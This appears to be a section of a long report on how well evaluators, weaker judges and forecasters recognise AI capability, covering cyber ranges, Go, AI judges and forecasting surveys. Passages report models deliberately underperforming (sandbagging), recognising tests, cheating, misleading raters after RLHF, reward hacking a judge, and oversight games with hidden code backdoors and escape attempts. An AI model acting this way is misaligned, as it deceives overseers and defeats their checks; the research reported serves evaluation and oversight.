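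METR would agree with the direction of this criticism. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and it has found that models do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. The size of Naam's ratios is less secure, because he did not compare measured horizons and because 80% horizons are a weak point of the method. Thomas Kwa explains in a January 2026 note for METR that a curve with only two adjustable numbers cannot fit its middle and its ends separately. When a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, which can lower the 80% horizon even if the model got no worse at any task.

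### Five months to build, beaten at the first attempt

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can carry out cyberattacks on simulated computer networks called ranges. One range, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to attack. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

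Someone who counted only completed attacks would have seen no progress until that month. AISI also counted the steps models completed, which showed them getting closer to a full attack over a year and a half. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, published in March, reported that the average number of steps rose from 1.7 in August 2024 to 9.8 in February 2026 with the same computing budget.

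AISI then built harder ranges with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest one, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run without human help. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

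Experts had spent five months building the range, Faisal writes. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". This is a clear recent case of an incumbent underestimating the next step despite having expert staff, access to the models and every reason to be alert. The timetable alone made it likely that the range would not last. If cyber abilities grow as fast as METR's horizons, models' cyber horizons will become 2.6 times as long in the five months it takes to build such a test.

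The models found weaknesses that nobody had planted for them, but AISI had switched off their safeguards and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. The result therefore does not show that they could break into a company whose security staff were watching.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply, with 95% confidence, that the model's chance of success on that network is at least about 78%. Because all twelve runs attacked the same network, they don't show the limit of what the model could do elsewhere. The range was too hard for one generation of models and too easy for the next. AISI can still compare models by how cheaply they finish, a measure with no maximum score. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A later model that did the same for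 $5 would be measurably better, but the range could not show whether it could break into anything harder.

### Getting a model to do its best

A model can also score below its ability on a test that is hard enough to measure it. Evaluators use prompting, tools, computing budget or further training to bring out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. If they do too little of this, the score reflects their setup as much as the model's ability.

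When METR switched testing systems, it incidentally got a small measurement of how much the choice of system affects results. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes with the old system and 78 with the new one, while the older GPT-4o had 9.2 minutes with the old system and 6.0 with the new one. Statistical tests on the individual tasks confirmed that both models did better with the old system, probably because of its prompts and tools. But the three Claude models showed no clear difference, and o3's two results were almost identical on METR's enlarged set of tasks. The effect seems modest when a competent team is choosing between two reasonable setups.

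An AI system's test score can depend heavily on its computing budget. In its March paper, AISI found that letting models process 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) instead of 10 million improved their progress through the cyber ranges by up to 59%. The gains had not levelled off at the largest budget AISI tried, and getting them required no special skill. An evaluator with a small budget will therefore report a lower ability than a determined user could reach.

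Weak elicitation can also hide a ceiling effect. Suppose a model could complete 99% of a test but scores only 80% because of a clumsy setup. The evaluators see a score well within the test's informative range, calculate a narrow interval around it, and have no reason to look for harder tasks. The interval accounts for chance variation between tasks and runs, but not for the possibility that a better prompt or a bigger budget would have changed all the results.

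### When a model can tell it is being tested

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured it by asking models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts as coming from tests or real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have ranked the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models have improved a great deal since, so 83% is probably a low estimate for current ones.

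Awareness of being tested does not by itself lower a score. Most students try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A capability test becomes misleading only if the model also has some reason to do badly. Tests of behaviour are more vulnerable, because a model that acts well when it identifies a situation as a test may act differently when it does not. After early tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the safety group Apollo Research told Anthropic that the model's output mentioned being tested so often that further work of the same kind would provide little evidence either way about how well-behaved the model was.

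Apollo Research showed in 2024 that a model can deliberately underperform. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet read that high scores would lead its developers to remove its mathematical ability, its accuracy on an arithmetic test fell from 99% to 34%. Apollo supplied the motive, so the experiment doesn't show that models do this in ordinary evaluations. But it does show how far a score could understate a model's ability if the model did this, and evaluators couldn't identify the cause from the score alone.

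Evaluators therefore look at more than the score. When METR assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it used AI to review the reasoning the model wrote out as it worked. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, though METR found many instances of cheating in the review. OpenAI also answered a checklist about whether the results might be misleading. The review is useful only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing, and the checklist depends on the developer's candour.

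Evaluators can also check for hidden abilities by training a model further. Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that showed an ability only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without it. Training on a few high-quality examples was often enough. This is encouraging, because evaluators could use the same method whether a model was hiding an ability or had never received the right prompt. But people have to supply the examples, and the method becomes unreliable when the hidden ability exceeds their own, unless they can at least recognize a good answer when the model produces one.

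## Whether a weaker judge can tell how strong a performer is

People can sometimes recognize a good answer that they could not have produced. Judging the performer's overall strength is more difficult, because the judge has to estimate how the performer would do on harder problems than it has faced. In Go, for example, experts can badly misjudge a player's strength even with complete records of its games.

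### Five games from October

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, each trying to surround more territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a formal match. No program had beaten a professional before. Fan recalls on Google Arts & Culture that he had arrived "very confident".

In February 2016 Lee Sedol, a South Korean Go player with 18 world titles, predicted that he would beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1 in March. According to CTV News' *Human champion confident of beating computer in ancient Chinese game*, he judged from AlphaGo's October games that it was a few levels below him, and he thought it had not had enough time to improve. He said the result of a match in a year or two would be hard to guess.

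Other professionals had studied the same games and criticized the program's play. The match referee, Manning, calls one of its moves "particularly crass" in *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*. SiliconANGLE's *Google's AlphaGo "plays just like a human," says top ranked Go player* reports that Myungwan Kim, who holds the highest professional rank, thought it played gently and did not seem to understand the value of taking the initiative. SmartGo's *Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo* pointed out that Fan had made mistakes Lee Sedol was unlikely to make, and that Fan had still won two unofficial games. Hajin Lee, another professional, doubted that the program was ready for the world's best players but was more careful about its level, saying that it seemed stronger than Fan, "but I couldn't tell by how much".

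AlphaGo chose moves to raise its chance of winning, whatever the margin, so it had little reason to fight when it was ahead. Manning noticed that it was not very aggressive unless it was behind. AlphaGo's style may therefore have seemed gentle to Kim because Fan was not putting it under pressure. The games against Fan could show only as much strength as AlphaGo needed to beat him.

The day before the first game, Lee said he was a little nervous and might not win by the score he had predicted, according to The Korea Times' *Lee Se-dol confident about beating AlphaGo* (2016). AlphaGo won four of the five games. Google, DeepMind's owner, said this was "to everyone's surprise, including ours".

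In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move placed a stone in a largely open part of the board, where no experienced player would have put it. One commentator said he had thought it was a mistake. Google put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. A professional who plays such an odd move has usually blundered, so the commentators were applying a sensible rule, but it did not fit AlphaGo. The rule has exceptions among professionals too, since Google gives the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his only win. The oddness of move 37 did not show that it was brilliant, and neither did AlphaGo's victory in that game, since a strong player can win despite a mistake.

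### What a winning streak proves

Chess and Go players measure strength with Elo ratings, which turn the difference between two players into a chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − player's rating) ÷ 400))

The Elo rating formula uses the same curve as Rasch's formula for test questions, with an opponent in place of the question. It predicts that a player with a 400-point lead will win 91% of games.

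Google DeepMind (2017) later rated the October version of AlphaGo at about 3,100 and the version that played Lee at about 3,700. *Truth From Zero* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, gives a later version, AlphaGo Zero, a rating of 5,185 and puts that more than 1,500 points above the best human players, which implies that they were somewhat below 3,700 on this scale. If Lee was 400 points stronger than the October version, he would have beaten it 5–0 or 4–1 about 93% of the time. His forecast was probably good for the program he had studied.

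Lee misjudged how fast AlphaGo would improve. He had estimated its level from its games, but he seems to have judged its progress by how fast people improve. AlphaGo gained about 600 rating points in five months, enough for the new version to beat the old one in 97% of games. The October result was already a sign of this speed, because DeepMind rates Crazy Stone, an earlier Go program, at only about 1,900.

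A winning streak tells us less about a player's level than it seems to. If a player has a chance p of winning each game, the chance of winning n games in a row is p^n. The smallest skill gap between the player and the opponents that fits the streak, at 95% confidence, is the one where p^n = 5%.

| True gap in Elo points | Chance of winning one game | Chance of 10 out of 10 | Chance of 60 out of 60 |
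|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 74% | 5% | Almost none |
| 400 | 91% | 39% | 0.3% |
| 515 | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 97% | 83% |
| 2,000 | 99.999% | 99.99% | 99.9% |

Ten wins out of ten imply a gap of at least about 180 points. Around New Year 2017, an improved AlphaGo played 60 fast games online against various opponents and won them all. If those opponents were equally strong, the gap was at least about 515 points. Neither streak sets an upper limit on the gap. At the same level of confidence, Fan's five losses in the formal match show only that AlphaGo was at least about 35 points above him.

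Match results can set an upper limit on the gap only if the weaker player wins at least one game. Lee's one victory in five games implies, with 95% confidence, that AlphaGo was no more than about 800 Elo points ahead of him. Without such a win, the judge needs players of intermediate strength. A person 1,500 points below AlphaGo Zero would expect to win about one game in 5,600, which is too rare to measure the gap directly. But if one program is 500 points above the best humans, a second is 500 points above the first, and AlphaGo Zero is 500 points above the second, ordinary matches can measure each step. The total is reliable only if the steps add up, and they may not, because a program that is good at beating other programs may have a smaller advantage over people.

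### Checking an answer and producing one

Lee's games had a clear result because anyone who knows the rules can count the territory. Many other tasks are much easier to check than to do. Finding two whole numbers above one whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 works takes a few seconds.

Formal proofs are the most extreme example. A program such as Lean checks each line of a proof against fixed rules, without any insight into why the proof works or how anyone found it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) reports that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, which carried a million-dollar prize. In some cases, people with no formal mathematical expertise had prompted the agents. These people were far weaker mathematicians than the agents, but a proof checker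 can give them as good a reason to accept a result as an expert would have. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, because the checker only establishes that the conclusion follows.

Like a won game, a verified proof sets only a lower limit on the performer's ability.

A plan has no such checker. Suppose an AI system proposes a ten-year strategy for a company. The directors can check the arithmetic and look for contradictions, but they cannot compare the result with what another strategy would have produced. If the company fails, they may not be able to tell whether the plan was bad or the company was unlucky. Research judgment is also hard to assess, because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking. METR's staff faced this problem when they had to decide whether evaluations designed by models were useful. On such tasks,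 a judge's understanding limits what they can recognize.

### When the answer key is wrong

Even when answers are easy to check, someone usually has to work out the correct ones first. Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from experts across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. The problems required applying known techniques to new cases. Each had an answer, usually a number or set of numbers, that an agent could not easily guess.

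OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems when it had web access and could write and run code, at an average cost of under $3. Without web access it solved 46. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without web access. No agent solved the remaining problem, which was to find an equation that produces a given curve and depended partly on a loose reading of the question.

At first, the organizers thought Astra had made several more mistakes. When they consulted the experts who had contributed those problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Astra's answer matched the corrected one in every case.

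This is to be expected when a performer becomes more accurate than its answer key. Suppose the key is wrong on 6% of questions. If a model is wrong on 30%, about five-sixths of its disagreements with the key will be the model's errors, but if it is wrong on only 2%, about three-quarters will be the key's. A grader who still counts every disagreement as the model's mistake would score it at 92% when it deserves 98%.

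The experts could correct their solutions because the problems had definite answers and they knew to recheck the ones where Astra's answer differed from the key. When Astra's answer matched the key, they had no such reason to recheck, so an error in both would have gone unnoticed. Shared errors are a real possibility because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

The physicists are less impressed by the agents' research judgment. In their experience, an agent asked for new problems dwells on details that a person would find uninteresting, and an agent stuck on a problem is slow to switch to an easier one that is just as interesting. They say that they cannot quantify these impressions and that other researchers may have found otherwise. Physicists themselves only partly agree on what makes a problem interesting, so a judge who finds an agent's question dull cannot easily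 tell whether the agent's taste is bad or just unfamiliar, as with move 37. Bad taste is more likely for now, because agents working alone had not made a notable breakthrough in physics by October 2026.

### AI models as judges

Overseers who can't check a strong model's work themselves may have a weaker model they trust check it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well this works by having models play four games. In Debate, two models argued for opposite answers to a question and a third chose between them. In Mafia, five villagers tried to identify a secret killer among them. In Backdoor Code, one model hid a flaw in a program and another inspected it. In Wargames, one model played an AI trying to escape from a company while another tried to stop it.

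They gave each model one Elo rating as overseer and another as the party being overseen. They then fitted lines relating these ratings to the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used the lines to estimate the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger in general ability. A trusted model could oversee the stronger model directly or through a chain, in which it oversees a slightly stronger model, which then oversees the next. Every link must succeed, so a chain of three links that each succeed 80% of the time succeeds only 51% of the time.

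Even with the best number of links, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates generally fell further as the gap widened. The Debate rate is close to chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. In the other three games, a player acting at random would almost never win.

The effect of ability on performance is more encouraging for Debate than for Backdoor Code. In Debate, stronger judges did better on most question sets, while stronger debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors. But stronger attackers wrote more flaws that worked, not ones that were harder to detect, so their advantage may stop growing once every model can write working flaws.

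These percentages are rough because Engels and colleagues got them by extending straight lines fitted to early-2025 models playing assigned roles. Their scale of general ability also depends on human votes. If voters cannot tell which of two very strong models is better, a large difference in ability will show up as a small gap in ratings. Overseeing a model rated 400 points higher than its overseer could then be harder near the top of the scale than lower down.

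AI judges have another weakness if they make the same mistakes as the models they grade. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this by how often two models agree beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance. The basic calculation is:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The study used a refined version of this measure that also accounts for which wrong answers the models give and how confident they are.

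Nine models graded the written answers of 39 models without seeing the correct ones. Judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, a Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. Accuracy explains part of the correlation, since strong models tend to resemble strong judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

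In a separate comparison of 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The results come from older models and don't establish that similarity causes the favourable grades. But they weaken the case for relying on a panel of AI judges. If three judges each miss a certain kind of error 20% of the time, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time if their mistakes are independent, but 20% of the time if they share the same blind spot. Their agreement will then look like confirmation. A chain of overseers has the same problem when each model shares the blind spots of the one above it.

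### Training a model against its judge

A performer can also become harder to judge because its developers train it to please the judge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward a model for answers that people approve of, usually using a second model that predicts their ratings. This training can improve the answers or only make them look better.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could tell how well two small models performed. They hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge computer programs, with ten minutes per program. For the passages, they trained one version of the model on ratings from this kind of task and another on general preferences from Chatbot Arena.

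| Task | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task ratings | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passages, general preferences | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' answers were barely more accurate after the training, but people approved of them more often. Each passage had two possible answers and raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, so they would have done better by guessing. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, so they weren't trying less hard. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the students wrote.

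The result is now much weaker evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that assigned the rewards was not given the passages at all, so it could reward an answer for sounding right but could not check whether it was right. The original researchers replied that limited information was part of a realistic design, though their paper had not mentioned it.

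Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, using a newer model and the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they went back to the shortened passages with the newer model, it learned little but still didn't show the original effect. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. The human raters accepted more wrong answers from the models they saw, but normal training may not produce such models. The critics do not dispute the general risk, and say that optimizing for user feedback has already caused it in commercial products.

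*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides further evidence for the original claim. It reports that training on human feedback raised the share of answers with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also made empty rhetoric, unverified claims and misleading half-truths more common in a marketplace test set.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer et al., 2026) provides a cleaner test, with an AI judge in place of people. The Google DeepMind team trained a model on hard mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging model judged its answer correct. They knew the true answers but used them only to track accuracy. The rewards kept rising, but the model's accuracy peaked early and then fell, and the judge became steadily worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. An overseer who saw only the judge's scores would have thought the model was still improving.

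The researchers then added a critic, which earned more reward when the judge rejected the answer. With its help, the judge stayed about as reliable as it had been at the start. The model's best accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to the 77.3% reached by training directly on the true answers. More importantly, the model stayed accurate as training continued. Where nobody knows the right answers, developers cannot tell when performance has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

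Weakening the judge further made the model exploit it sooner, although an extra round of debate could compensate. The gap in ability was also modest, since the judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments, critiques kept getting longer, and the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which kept the contest balanced but left the critic less room to explain a subtle error.

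## How well experts and developers have recognized AI progress so far

Lee Sedol probably judged the AlphaGo of October 2015 about right, but he expected too little improvement by March 2016. Forecasting surveys can show whether people who follow AI make the same mistake. They also record what people believed before anyone knew the result, which most of the historical cases do not.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

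In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with an exceptionally accurate record on geopolitical questions. They made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025 the organizers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four AI results that then happened:

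| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

It is fairer to count the four results as one large surprise than as four, because better language models would raise all four scores at once. If the results were unrelated, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts' figures.

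The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The superforecasters' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air was 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 60 times. General caution about new technology therefore can't explain why they underestimated progress in AI.

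Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Someone who expects little change will score well on such questions but miss the few large changes, as the Foreign Office researcher did by denying every year that war was coming. Forecasters' accuracy also had no clear relationship with their views on long-term risks, so the results do not show whose longer-term forecasts to trust.

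An earlier contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had less one-sided results. Most of its AI questions were settled before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to an analysis on the website of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, the site's combined forecasts narrowly beat chance, and the biggest misses showed no clear pattern.

### A panel that answers every month

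Each month, the institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score any model would get on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

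The models seemed to have made five years of expected progress in a few weeks. But the score came from only 15 problems, as a commenter on the post points out. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, for a total of three different problems, while GPT-5.2 solved five. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate, given five out of 15, is about 12% to 62%. The experts were wrong about the score, but 15 problems are too few to show how badly they misjudged the models.

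The panel's forecast of time horizons is more informative. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panelists predicted the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The rise from 1.5 hours was about 84% of the increase that the experts expected by the end of the year.

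The median expert forecast a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which implies a doubling about every seven months, METR's long-run rate. In January, METR had reported a doubling time of 131 days for recent models, which would have brought the figure to about 5.8 hours by the end of the year. This faster rate had been public for three months, but some panelists may have distrusted it because it covered fewer years and came from a test that was running out of hard tasks.

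Panelists have raised their expectations somewhat. In 2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale that goes up to ten, with electricity at eight. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These revisions are small for nine months of rapid progress, but they may be reasonable, because society may not change as quickly as test scores rise.

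Some of the panel's questions cannot reveal a failure of recognition, because the panelists' own opinions decide the answer. One question is when most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. On another, the experts expected that 23% of panelists would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid progress best described the state of AI. If AI had made rapid progress and the panelists had not noticed, a forecast that few of them would say so would count as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the 23% as the chance of rapid progress and reworded it after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

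### A prize with a two-year wait

In August and September 2025, 277 of the panel's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports median estimates of 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

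OpenAI released a solution to one of the problems, Navier–Stokes, about a year later, in September 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several proof checkers. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

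The panel's question may still resolve as "no" for both 2027 and 2030, because it depends on the Clay institute's rules. A solution must appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance, and then at least two years must pass. A proof published in November 2026 could not count before November 2028. The institute has recognized only one problem as solved, and it made that award more than seven years after publication. A similar delay would last until late 2033. The experts could therefore score well for 2030 even though AI solved the problems much sooner than most of them seem to have expected.

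The rules also make the forecasts hard to interpret. An expert who saw a 40% chance of a solution by 2028, and an even chance that the Clay institute would accept it by 2030, would have answered 20%. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on the panel, noticed the two-year rule and cut his forecast for 2027 to 2%. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he gives 40% for 2030, about twice the median of either group. The experts' forecasts for 2030 also varied widely, with a quarter giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

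The panelists' written reasons are better evidence of what they believed. Many who gave low forecasts argued that language models could not do such work because it required deep new concepts and perhaps a new kind of AI system. One expert wrote that current models could apply known techniques but produced results that top mathematicians would find very easy. This may have been a fair description of the models of 2025, but as a prediction about their successors it was wrong within fifteen months.

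Panelists also disagreed about whom to believe. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. That June the president of the Clay institute said AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about them. Panelists with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored him or dismissed corporate announcements. Hassabis was wrong about which company would publish first, but his date was off by only about two months.

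Discounting AI companies' claims about their own products is usually sensible. In December 2024 Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, wrote that AI would probably surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. The best model METR had measured by then still failed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person five hours. Mayland tried to judge whether Hassabis was "a serious person", which is reasonable for an outsider who cannot see a company's unpublished results.

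### Virology on paper and in the laboratory

Experts made a larger error about biology. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Most expected it to take until after 2030 for an AI model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in complicated laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

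Individual virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The people who built the test write in SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that they were also surprised to find that models had begun to surpass experts a year earlier. The forecasters were therefore probably predicting for the 2030s an ability that models largely already had, though nobody had run a test that could show it.

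The date mattered because the experts had also estimated how much the ability would raise the risk of an epidemic. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the best team. By their own estimates, the risk could have been five times as high as they thought.

A later experiment caught forecasters making the opposite mistake. A non-profit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some could use the internet, and others could also use AI models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report what 77 forecasters had predicted:

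| Who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast of superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Only about nine people in total succeeded, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from AI. But even on a generous reading of the results, the success rate with AI was at most about 13%, half of what the median forecaster expected. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, although the groups were too small to rank reliably.

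AI models could answer questions about laboratory problems better than virologists, but access to similar models did not measurably help beginners do laboratory work. The forecasters had expected a lower test score and thought it would translate into more practical help than it did. After learning that the beginners had not measurably benefited, they lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%, although o3's test score alone would have been a reason to raise it.

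### Forecasts that came close

The 2025 AI Digest survey is the best evidence that people can forecast AI progress well, at least a year ahead. It asked 421 people for their expectations for the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with the survey's organizers:

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
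| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

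The forecasters expected large gains and were mostly right. They underestimated progress in computer use and cybersecurity, and overestimated it in software repairs. Their worst error was on revenue. The starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error, because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did.

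These people had an easier task than the tournament's forecasters in 2022. They had to look only a year ahead, and some of them answered after OpenAI had announced o3's results, which had already raised the best FrontierMath score to 24%. Most tests also have a maximum score, which limits how much anyone can overestimate. The people surveyed were also not typical experts. The AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected such machines after 2030 forecast about as well, so enthusiasm alone does not explain the good results.

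Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in that survey, soon thought her forecast for 2026 had been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, she had predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, and she went higher in case progress had accelerated.

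In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, though with a very wide interval, and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could build tasks long enough to measure it.

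In November METR measured the best public models at up to 27 hours on its harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below her revised one. The comparison is imperfect, because the new tasks differ from the old ones and the companies have stronger unreleased models. But so far her first forecast looks more accurate than her revised one. Like the American analysts of Soviet missiles, she may have overreacted to a recent surprise.

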